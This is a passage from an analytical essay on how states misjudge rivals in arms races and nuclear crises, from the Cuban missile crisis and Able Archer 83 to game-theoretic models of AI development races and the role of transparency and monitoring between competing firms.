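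Alibek writes that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme more carefully. In December 1991 he visited former American weapons sites, found no programme, and changed his mind. He left for the United States the following year.

Alibek's account is good evidence of what people in the programme told each other, but weaker evidence of why it existed. He joined in 1975, after Soviet leaders had decided to expand it, so he could not say from experience what they believed at the time. He also had a reason to remember his work as defensive. The Soviet Union had studied biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov urged its leaders to put modern genetics to military use, which also brought money to a neglected science. Belfield says only that fear of American cheating was at least part of the reason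 for the programme, and notes that a large military and industrial lobby had a stake in it.

American deception may have made the suspicion worse. David Wise's *Cassidy's Run* (2000) recounts how, for about two decades from the late 1950s, the FBI and the US Army used a sergeant, Joseph Cassidy, to feed Soviet intelligence false information about American nerve gas. Raymond Garthoff argued in the same year that the FBI had also used double agents to suggest, falsely, that the United States was keeping a secret biological weapons programme after Nixon had renounced such weapons.

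There is little evidence that this deception mattered. The nerve gas operation is much better documented than the biological one, and no publicly known Soviet record shows that leaders expanded their programme because of what double agents told them. The leaders might have cheated anyway, because the convention gave them little reason to fear getting caught.

The United States greatly underestimated the Soviet programme until another scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. This ignorance may have had one benefit, since some American leaders would have wanted to restart their own programme if they had known the scale of the Soviet one in the 1970s. But it also meant that nobody was pressing the Soviet Union to stop while its scientists were developing smallpox as a weapon.

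### Was it wrong to race?

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, replied that Belfield was judging with hindsight. The atomic scientists did not know that Germany had given up on building a bomb. If they had held back and Germany had not given up, a murderous dictatorship might have become the only nuclear power. Ruhl thinks that they and the American government made the right decision, given their uncertainty. On the missile gap, he notes that the Soviet Union did seem poised to dominate in rockets when it launched Sputnik. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* likewise calls the agency's forecasts "reasonable, although erroneous".

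Ruhl's point applies strongly to the German case. In the earlier arms race example, a state had reason to build if it saw more than a one in seven chance that its rival would build. If the loss from being caught unarmed rises from 8 to 50, that threshold falls to about 2%. Anyone who thought a German bomb would mean losing the war to Hitler therefore had reason to build one even if they considered a German bomb unlikely.

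Belfield largely agrees. He had already written that the scientists were arguably right to join the project given what they knew, and in his reply he called American actions in 1939–42 and around 1957–59 defensible. But he thinks accurate information would have been valuable, and finds it striking that learning the truth, in 1944 and in 1961, did not stop either build-up. These two points are in tension, because if officials carried on after learning the truth, learning it earlier might not have changed much either. But the truth may have mattered more in 1942, when the United States had spent little on the bomb and few people's careers depended on it, than in late 1944, when it had built whole towns to produce one.

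Uncertainty about a rival justifies only some responses. The main fear in the late 1950s was that Soviet missiles would destroy American bombers on the ground. The United States reduced that danger by keeping some bombers ready to take off within minutes and by putting missiles on submarines. Both measures were worth taking even if the Soviet force turned out to be small. Building ever more land-based missiles is harder to defend because, as Jervis pointed out, they give an advantage to whoever fires first once they are accurate enough.

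Another reader objected that Belfield had concentrated on cases in which a government overestimated its rival. Belfield had mentioned the Soviet bomb of 1949 as an example of an underestimate, but he left such cases out of his conclusions. He answered that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to measure how often governments make each kind of mistake. He suspects that overestimates are more common, because governments are fearful and their armed forces want money. Ruhl, however, points to races in which governments judged their rivals accurately or even underestimated them. Neither knew of a systematic count.

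## How can a misread signal start a nuclear war?

In a nuclear crisis, a government may be wrong about whether an attack has already begun and have only minutes to find out, whereas it usually has years to discover that it has misjudged a rival's weapons programme.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) studied how fear of being attacked first could lead two governments into a war that neither wants. In his example, a householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Each also knows that the other is thinking this, which gives him one more reason to shoot. Schelling asked whether the same thing could happen to perfectly rational players, with a small initial chance of attack growing as each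 took account of the other's fear. Suspicion spreads in a similar way in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model, but there a government that waits only falls behind in arms.

### When striking first looks safer

Let *p* be a government's estimate of the chance that its rival is about to attack. Let *D* be the damage the government would suffer if the rival struck first, and *S* the damage it would avoid by striking first and destroying some of the rival's weapons. If the government waits, its expected damage is *pD*, whereas if it strikes, it suffers *D* − *S* for certain, because the rival will retaliate with its remaining weapons. Striking first therefore looks better when *pD* is greater than *D* − *S*, or when *p* is greater than 1 − *S*/*D*.

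Suppose a rival's first strike would kill 100 million of a country's people, but the country could cut this to 20 million by striking first (these numbers are invented). Then *S* is 80 million, and the government has a reason to strike if it thinks an attack is more than 20% likely. If the rival keeps most of its missiles on submarines that nobody can find, striking first might save only 5 million people, and the threshold rises to 95%. The rival's second-strike capability therefore protects both sides. The government's own submarines also help, because they give the rival less reason to attack, which lowers *p*.

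This counts only one country's dead. A government that was reluctant to kill millions of foreigners on a suspicion would have a higher threshold.

A false alarm is much more dangerous when a government already expects trouble. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. The table shows what a government would conclude from an alarm on a calm day and in a crisis, and what it would do under the two thresholds above.

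| | Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance after the alarm | If the rival's missiles are vulnerable | If they are secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calm day** | 0.01% | about 9% | Wait | Wait |
| **Crisis** | 1% | about 91% | Strike | Wait |

The 1% in the crisis row must include the chance that the rival will misread something. If the government sends its bombers into the air as a precaution, the rival may see this as a sign of attack. The government can foresee that reaction, so taking the precaution gives it more reason to fear the rival.

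Disarmament can make this problem worse. In *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) points out that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual advice to limit missiles. Suppose a country needs 20 surviving missiles to deter its rival, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If both sides have 200, an all-out attack leaves the victim with about 100. If a treaty cuts both sides to 30, the same kind of attack leaves about 15, too few to deter the rival.

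### What Washington did not know about Cuba

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites and invade the island. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and kept an invasion force ready. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles.

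Almost 43,000 Soviet troops were in Cuba during the missile crisis, according to an account the National Security Archive (2013) compiled from Soviet military documents. American intelligence thought there were far fewer. *New declassified Russian documents change the history of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a popular article from We Are The Mighty, gives an estimate of 4,000 without dating it. At the height of the crisis the estimate was around 10,000, less than a quarter of the true number. An American invasion force expecting to fight mainly Cubans would have met a large Soviet force, and Khrushchev would have had to decide how to respond to thousands of Soviet deaths.

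The Soviet Union had also sent 98 tactical nuclear warheads, which are for use on or near a battlefield. Eighty were for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles, 12 were for short-range Luna rockets, and six were bombs for aircraft. American planners assumed that warheads for the long-range missiles were on the island, although nobody had found any. But they discounted the possibility of tactical warheads, even after photographs taken by 25 October showed Luna launchers, which could fire nuclear or conventional rockets. They mistook the cruise missiles for a conventional type used to defend the coast.

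The true numbers came out slowly. At a conference in Havana in January 1992, the retired Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov said there had been nine short-range rockets with nuclear warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The figure of 98 comes from later documentary work and includes weapons that Gribkov's nine did not. For the long-range missiles, the National Security Archive and Norris's (2012) count of both sides' nuclear forces both give 60 warheads.

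Robert McNamara, the defence secretary in 1962, said after the Havana conference that if Soviet forces had fired tactical nuclear weapons at American troops, the chance of nuclear retaliation would have been 99%. It is less clear that they would have fired them. A draft order would have let Soviet commanders use the weapons against an American attack if they could not reach Moscow. The defence minister never signed it, though Gribkov and others said he gave permission orally. On 27 October Moscow sent a cable forbidding the weapons' use without its orders. The National Security Archive concludes that the commanders would still, in all likelihood, have used them in their first salvo. That seems too confident given the cable, but the commanders were physically able to disobey it.

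Because the tactical warheads were secret, they did nothing to deter an invasion. Kennedy's more hawkish advisers recommended invading without knowing the main danger. If they had known, the case for invading would probably have been weaker, though some might have argued for a sudden air strike before Soviet troops could disperse the warheads.

The Americans also did not know that four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American warships found one of them, B-59, and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and could not tell whether a war had started. Vadim Orlov, an officer on B-59, later recalled that the captain ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and that other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other veterans doubt that the captain came close to firing it. Kennedy had chosen the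 blockade as the cautious alternative to an invasion, but the blockade brought the warships and the submarine together. Knowing about the torpedoes would have made the blockade look riskier, but it would not have made an invasion any safer.

The Soviet tactical warheads nearly stayed in Cuba because the Americans didn't know about them. Khrushchev had promised to remove only what Kennedy called offensive weapons, and Moscow at first planned to leave the tactical warheads and train Cubans to use them. Fidel Castro begged to keep them, pointing out that the Americans didn't know they were there. But Moscow's envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, had found Castro too hard to control and told him the warheads had to go. They left on 1 December, on a ship whose cargo American intelligence knew nothing about.

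### The war scare of 1983

Relations between the superpowers were again very bad by 1983. In March, President Reagan gave his "evil empire" speech and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The United States was about to station missiles in West Germany that Soviet leaders said could hit Moscow. Many senior Soviet officers also remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941.

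The KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, had begun a project to detect a Western attack in advance. It was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", and Soviet allies helped with it. Officers planned to look for signs such as unusually full car parks at the White House, large blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock, and museums moving their treasures to safety.

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, in which headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, reported that it had alarmed Moscow. He later said that on 8 or 9 November he had seen an urgent telegram suggesting that the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun.

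In May 1984 the American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. In February 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advised the White House, rejected that judgement as overconfident. Its report, based on more than 75 interviews and hundreds of documents, found that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". The report remained secret until 2015, when *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) called it the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real.

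The board's case rests largely on what Soviet forces did. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions, many more than during earlier exercises, and grounded other aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many as possible ready for combat. Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. NATO had given the Soviets some reason for concern. American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads, and the wider series of exercises included an airlift of 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

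Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to raise American readiness. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might be afraid. It also criticised officials for assuming that the Kremlin must know the United States would not start a war. Jervis found the same mistake in the 1949 hearing on NATO.

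In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc to argue that Soviet leaders never thought NATO's 1983 Able Archer exercise was a cover for an attack. He traces most of the evidence for a near-war to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Gordievsky said that Moscow sent KGB stations a telegram during the exercise reporting an alert at US bases, but nobody has found it, and KGB officers who were at the Washington embassy do not remember one. He also said that KGB stations had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it.

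In Miles's account, RYaN was a research project into using computers to analyse intelligence. In 1983 the KGB and its partners were still arguing about which signs to include, and they did not settle the list of 292 until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. Such a system seems unlikely to have persuaded anyone to start a nuclear war.

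An East German military report also described the exercise's script in advance and explained that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear release network and believed they would recognise a real order. A preemptive strike would have required the involvement of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership body, which discussed only domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise. Several former Soviet commanders and diplomats have said that there was never a war scare.

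Miles also points to a false alarm on 26 September, when a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, dismissed the warning at once, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement. Miles thinks that commanders who expected an attack would have challenged him. The General Staff behaved like the government on a calm day in the table above.

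The board and Miles relied on different evidence. The board had all the American intelligence on Soviet forces but did not know what Soviet leaders were thinking. Miles has better evidence about the leaders, but it comes mainly from their allies' files and later interviews. Most KGB archives are still closed, and former officials may not want to admit that they panicked. Miles emphasizes that the alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise reached its nuclear phase, but by the board's account the aircraft stayed grounded until the 10th.

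On present evidence, Miles is probably right that Soviet leaders did not come close to ordering a strike, but the Soviet alert still carried risk. If Perroots had raised his own forces' alert in response, each side would have seen the other preparing, and Soviet commanders who had been sure they were watching an exercise might have begun to doubt it.

### Conventional attacks that look nuclear

In 1983 NATO was only conducting an exercise. In a real war between nuclear powers, a conventional attack might damage the systems the victim uses to detect a nuclear attack or control its nuclear weapons. Analysts call this mixing of nuclear and conventional forces entanglement. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also applies the term to missiles that can carry either kind of warhead and to nuclear and conventional forces that share bases.

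James Acton, a physicist at Carnegie, has done much of the research on threats to warning and command systems. American early-warning satellites would detect a nuclear attack on the United States, but they also help defend against conventional missiles in Europe. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes how Russia might attack these satellites to help its conventional missiles get through, and how the attack would look to Americans like preparation for a nuclear war.

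Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, calls this "misinterpreted warning" and describes a second danger, the "damage-limitation window". Even if Washington understood that Russia had attacked the satellites for conventional reasons, it might fear losing its ability to defend itself in a nuclear war and feel pressure to act while it still could. A third danger, crisis instability, is the one Schelling had in mind, where a state fears losing its nuclear weapons unless it uses them.

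China may become more exposed to crisis instability. It seems to be considering launching its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, at least during crises (Acton 2019, *For Better or for Worse*). If the United States then hit Chinese warning systems to win a conventional battle, Chinese leaders could fear losing their missiles to an attack they could not detect.

New conventional weapons can create reasons to attack warning systems. Early-warning satellites are probably the best means of spotting the launch of long-range hypersonic gliders, which ballistic-missile warning radars mostly cannot detect. If the United States deployed gliders with conventional warheads, Russia would use its satellites to watch for them, and the United States would have a reason to attack those satellites. States could build separate systems for nuclear and conventional war, but using the same systems for both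 is cheaper. The United States has also cut back on spares since the Cold War to save money.

Better surveillance may have a similar effect. CSIS's *Advanced Situational Awareness and Implications for Integrated Deterrence* argues that stable deterrence depends partly on each side's ability to hide some of its nuclear weapons. In the earlier example, a sensor that could find the rival's submarines might raise the lives saved by striking first from 5 million to 80 million. That would lower the threshold from 95% to 20%, so one country's better knowledge of its rival would put both in greater danger.

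There is very little evidence about how a government would respond to an attack on its early-warning system. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. That is mildly reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to fear that a nuclear attack from Ukraine would follow. An American attack on the same radar would have been much more frightening.

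### What survival can tell us

The fact that neither 1962 nor 1983 led to nuclear war is only weak evidence that the risk was not enormous. If the Cuban crisis had a 30% chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would still probably have avoided one. Suppose there had been ten such crises. The chance of avoiding nuclear war in all ten would be about 3% if each carried a 30% risk, 35% if each carried a 10% risk, and 90% if each carried a 1% risk. Avoiding war ten times would therefore be strong evidence against a 30% risk, but would do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk. If any of these crises had caused human extinction, nobody would be here to record it, so survivors would see no such crisis in their history however high the risk had been.

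Individual decisions prevented a war each time. In October 1962, Khrushchev turned back ships carrying missiles, and Moscow forbade its commanders to use tactical warheads on their own. Leaders who fear nuclear war might show such restraint again. In 1983, however, Perroots acted on instinct, and another officer might have followed the usual practice of matching an alert. Even after the use of one nuclear torpedo, leaders would have had chances to stop before a global war, although McNamara's 99% suggests that he did not expect them to stop at the first step.

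The list of close calls is unreliable. Americans didn't learn about the tactical warheads in Cuba for thirty years, and other incidents may still be undisclosed. Historians may also decide that some famous close calls were less dangerous than they seemed. Miles notes that so few cases are known that reinterpreting one can change the overall picture. Access to the evidence can also get worse. In November 2025 the National Security Archive (2025) republished records on Able Archer that the State Department had quietly deleted from its official history.

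## Does knowing more about a rival make a technology race safer?

States racing to develop a dangerous technology are tempted to skimp on testing, although an accident could harm them all. A state that learns how advanced its rival is might feel less pressure to rush if it is far ahead, or might cut its safety work if the rival is close behind. Several formal models compare these effects, and their results differ on which is stronger.

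### Three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, though it says the model also fits other races with a large prize for coming first. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works properly. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

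A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that team. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *m*. A low *m* means differences in capability are small, so a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety. The outcome depends on what the teams know when they choose how much to skimp.

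Under shared uncertainty, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research when they wrote, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Both teams choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*m*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains *εes*/*m*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The two effects cancel when *s* = *m*/(2*e*).

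Under information asymmetry, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* has a chance *x*/*m* of being the stronger one, and stronger teams have more room to be safe. Suppose both teams set their safety at a fraction *k* of their capability. Their scores are then (1 − *k*)*x*, so a team that cuts its safety by *ε* can beat a rival whose capability is up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) above its own. The chance of meeting such a rival is *ε*/(*m*(1 − *k*)), and beating it is worth *ekx*. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by *εx*/*m*. The gain and loss balance when *ek* = 1 − *k*, so *k* = 1/(1 + *e*). The stronger team wins, and the higher of two capabilities averages 2*m*/3, so the winner's expected safety is 2*m*/(3(1 + *e*)).

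If both capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap between them, *g*. The weaker team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *g* below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − *g* to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore gains the weaker team nothing if *s* is at most *g*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *g*/*e*. The average gap is *m*/3, so the winner's expected safety is *m*/(3*e*).

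These results agree with the paper's general formulas, which cover any number of teams. The table uses an enmity of 0.5. The expressions in its second column hold only while every safety level is below 1, so the figures for *m* = 3 come from the paper's formulas for races where some teams choose complete safety.

| What each team knows | Winner's expected safety | Chance of disaster if *m* = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if *m* = 3 |
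|---|---|---|---|
| **No capabilities** | *m*/(2*e*) | 50% | 0% |
| **Its own capability** | 2*m*/(3(1 + *e*)) | 78% | 8% |
| **Both capabilities** | *m*/(3*e*) | 67% | 16% |

Whether knowing more makes the race more dangerous depends on *m* and enmity, so the paper's abstract is too simple when it says that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. When *m* is 0.5, the danger rises when teams learn their own capabilities but falls again when they learn each other's. The body of the paper acknowledges that public information can be safer than private when *m* and enmity are low. With an enmity of 0.5, private information becomes the safer of the two when *m* reaches about 1.7. With private information, a team takes risks only if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. As *m* grows, it becomes rare for both teams to be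 weak much faster than it becomes rare for the race to be close.

Complete ignorance is the safest state in both columns, but a government already knows about its own laboratories, so it can only choose whether to share that knowledge.

Lower enmity always reduces the danger in this model, and it can matter more than information. If *m* is 0.5 and capabilities are public, cutting enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. Making private capabilities public while enmity stays at 0.5 lowers it only from 78% to 67%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes one way to lower enmity. Firms agree in advance that the winner will give part of any enormous profit to good causes, so losing is less bad for them. Enmity would halve if they pledged half the profit to causes they valued as highly as their own profits. Firms probably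 value good causes less than that, and the winner might also break its promise.

### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of their model but drops this assumption. Two states compete to build a powerful military technology. As before, each has a capability and gives up some performance for safety, but better performance now raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it.

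How much a performance lead improves a state's chance of winning depends on the race's decisiveness, *d*. A state that leads by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*dk*)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *d* is 1, about 65% when *d* is 6 and 88% when *d* is 20. As *d* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100% and the model approaches the earlier one.

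Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive when the technology is an improvement on an existing one. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains more by cutting corners.

Disclosure leads states to compete less if they find they are far apart in capability, but to cut safety to win if they find they are close. For example, suppose that in the perfectly decisive version, *m* and enmity are both 0.5 and the leader has a capability of 0.45. If the leader doesn't know its rival's capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it learns that the rival's capability is only 0.05, it raises its safety to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If it learns that the rival's capability is 0.40, it lowers its safety to 0.1 and the chance rises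 to 90%.

Averaged over all possible capability gaps, public information is safer than private unless decisiveness is high. In the paper's main illustration, with *m* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous than private when decisiveness (*d*) rises above 6. When capabilities are public, near ties cause most of the danger. If luck plays a larger part, cutting corners in a near tie improves a state's chance of winning by less, so both states quickly become more careful. With private information, a state doesn't know whether it is in a near tie, so its safety level responds more slowly.

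Openness is not always harmful in a highly decisive race. The race with disaster chances of 78% and 67% was perfectly decisive, yet it was safer with public information. For the values in the paper's illustration, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a disaster chance of about 49% in a perfectly decisive race, whether capabilities are private or public. The case for secrecy therefore depends on high enmity and large differences in capability as well as a decisive race, and even then the benefit may be small.

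The effect of a wide gap is also less certain than it appears in this model. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model by Stafford and others, in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A state that is far behind may take greater risks if it cannot accept losing.

### If the loser can cause the disaster

The loser's safety can matter too, because states often run dangerous tests long before anyone has won. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, for example, did not depend on whether the Soviet Union was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, rather than the winner's alone. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's safety gets more weight, whatever the states know about each other.

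In the perfectly decisive race with no information, with *m* and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if only the winner's safety counts. It rises to about 63% if both states' safety counts equally, because caution still slows a state just as much, but some of the benefit now goes to its rival, whose success it doesn't much want. With private or public information, the loser is also likely to be the less capable state, which tends to take more risks to keep up.

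This weakens the case for relying on a careful leader. Even if the leading state has a comfortable margin and uses it for safety work, a reckless state in second place can harm everyone.

### Do past races fit the model?

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example for each combination of public or private capabilities and a small or large gap between rivals. The space race is their example of a small gap that became public. The United States had not hurried its satellite programme before Sputnik, but made it a priority afterwards. A launch attempt failed in December 1957, and another succeeded the next month. The United States does seem to have sped up because it learned that its rival was close.

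Their example of hidden capabilities and a large gap is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States wrongly thought the gap favoured the Soviet Union. They suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its capabilities. But the American build-up continued even after the United States learned the truth in 1961.

Their other two examples are weaker evidence. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race, but neither superpower was competing with it to build them first. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons and chose not to. That might reflect a public gap they couldn't close, but there are many other possible explanations. Most of the cases also concern how fast states built weapons, whereas the model predicts how safely they develop a technology.

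The history of the atomic bomb fits better with the claim about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and the United States began to spend heavily on building one. But it had also entered the war by then, so greater enmity could explain the change.

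If beliefs about decisiveness affect safety, exaggerated claims about rapid and certain progress are dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype could persuade states to cut corners in a race still decided mostly by luck. A state might also cut corners only because it thinks its rival believes the hype.

### Restraint that depends on being seen

In both of these models, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the other's choice. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead follow two competing firms over time. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* examines when such firms would slow down voluntarily. It appeared in September 2026, shortly after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to do so.

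At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed between those limits. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits. The firms can pace, developing only as fast as safety research allows, or race at full speed.

Suppose full-speed progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 1 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 0.5. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 1. If both firms pace forever, advancing only as fast as safety research, each gets 1/0.75, or about 1.33. If both race, each gets 1/(0.5 + *h*), where *h* is the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while technology is ahead of safety. When *h* is 0.3, racing is worth 1.25, so both firms would rather pace. They can do so if each promises to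 race if the other does.

This threat works less well if firms can hide their progress. In the paper's Proposition 4, a firm keeps a new model internal for a time *L* before deploying it, and its rival sees nothing until then. A firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead throughout that time. Once the rival notices and races too, both move at the same speed, so the rival never catches up.

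Secret racing would be worth 1/(0.25 + *h*) to the cheating firm if the rival never found out, and 1/(0.5 + *h*) if the rival found out at once. If the rival finds out after a lag of *L*, the value is a weighted average of the two, with a weight of e^(−(0.25 + *h*)*L*) on the value under immediate discovery. With a hazard of 0.3 and a lag of 1, cheating is worth about 1.49, more than the 1.33 from pacing, so restraint breaks down. The longest tolerable lag is the one at which cheating and pacing are worth the same.

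| Hazard | Value of racing if the rival finds out at once | Value of racing if the rival never finds out | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.2** | 1.43 | 2.22 | Pacing fails at any lag |
| **0.3** | 1.25 | 1.82 | 0.29 |
| **0.4** | 1.11 | 1.54 | 1.13 |
| **0.5** | 1.00 | 1.33 | No limit |

The units of time are arbitrary, so a lag of 0.29 does not mean a particular number of weeks. Better observation helps only when the hazard is between 0.25 and 0.5. Below 0.25, the firms would race even if they could see everything, because they don't fear disaster enough. From 0.5 upwards, a firm has no reason to cheat even if nobody would ever notice.

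Even then, it makes restraint possible but not certain. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, because a firm that expects its rival to race may do best by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal progress before deployment, for instance to outside evaluators.

### If nobody notices a firm has stopped

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a harsher choice, in which each firm develops its technology at full speed until it stops and can never restart. Only pushing the technology further creates danger, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

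If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, they don't race forever. At some point the danger becomes so great that a firm would not continue even to pull ahead of a rival that had stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so in every equilibrium, both firms stop by that point.

Now suppose news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, which hasn't noticed, keeps increasing the danger for both. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, though in others they do stop. If news is fast enough, and some further conditions hold, both firms stop in every equilibrium. Each still hopes the other will stop first, so they may go somewhat too far, but the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does.

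In the paper's worked example, a firm is willing to stop racing if its rival would take no more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice. Disaster would strike after an average of one unit if the firms kept racing, so at the 15-unit limit the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing the stop before disaster strikes. The firm is just willing to take that chance because stopping together is worth 10 units of current profit, while racing forever is worth about 1.2. Monitoring can therefore be very poor and still help, if each firm knows that the other would respond.

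They may not know this. The paper also considers firms that fear their rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. If this fear is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster news can make things worse at first, because each firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival has stopped. Each firm may then refuse to stop until the other has.

For example, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is longer than about 2.3, two rational firms could still stop together without waiting for proof. If it is between about 0.6 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below about 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems likely enough to hold out. This disastrous middle range exists only if firms put the chance that their rival is rational between about 7% and 12%, so the example is more a warning about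 partial improvements in monitoring than a general argument against monitoring.

### A rival's position and its conduct

These models are less contradictory than they look, because they cover different kinds of information. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. model what happens when a state learns how capable its rival is and how far ahead or behind. The Fudenberg-Koh papers cover what happens when a firm can observe its rival's conduct, such as whether the rival has slowed down or stopped.

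A state that knows its rival's position in the race can better judge how much it would gain by cutting back on safety. That gain may be large or small, so the knowledge can make the race more dangerous or safer. Knowing how the rival is behaving lets a state hold back on the condition that the rival does too. Slowing down is less risky for a state that will find out quickly if the rival doesn't do the same.

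Conduct matters in the Fudenberg-Koh models only because the players can respond to it. Two states that each choose once, at the same time, cannot reward each other's caution or punish each other's haste, but states that choose repeatedly can. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise this limit of their own model. They suggest that in a longer race where agreements are possible, information could let states base their choices on each other's behaviour.

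The same assumption changes the effect of rivalry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more enmity always makes a race more dangerous. In the main example in *Racing to Ruin*, cooperation is easier to sustain when each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits. Racing then hurts both firms more, so each has more to gain from stopping if that leads the other to stop too.

A single test of a rival's best AI system shows how advanced it is, and repeated tests also show whether the rival is keeping to an agreed pace. If the first test shows a near tie, it may encourage both sides to hurry. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm detects cheating by watching its rival's capability over time. But in the version of the model with hidden progress, both firms start level and know it. The model therefore does not show whether regular tests would still help if the first test revealed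 that one rival had a large lead.

Some evidence about how a rival behaves reveals little about its position in the race. An inspector might confirm that a laboratory had completed a required safety test without learning how powerful its latest system was. When the outcome of a race would be decisive and the rivals are hostile, this kind of evidence seems safer to share than a full account of each side's capabilities.

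### What the models leave out

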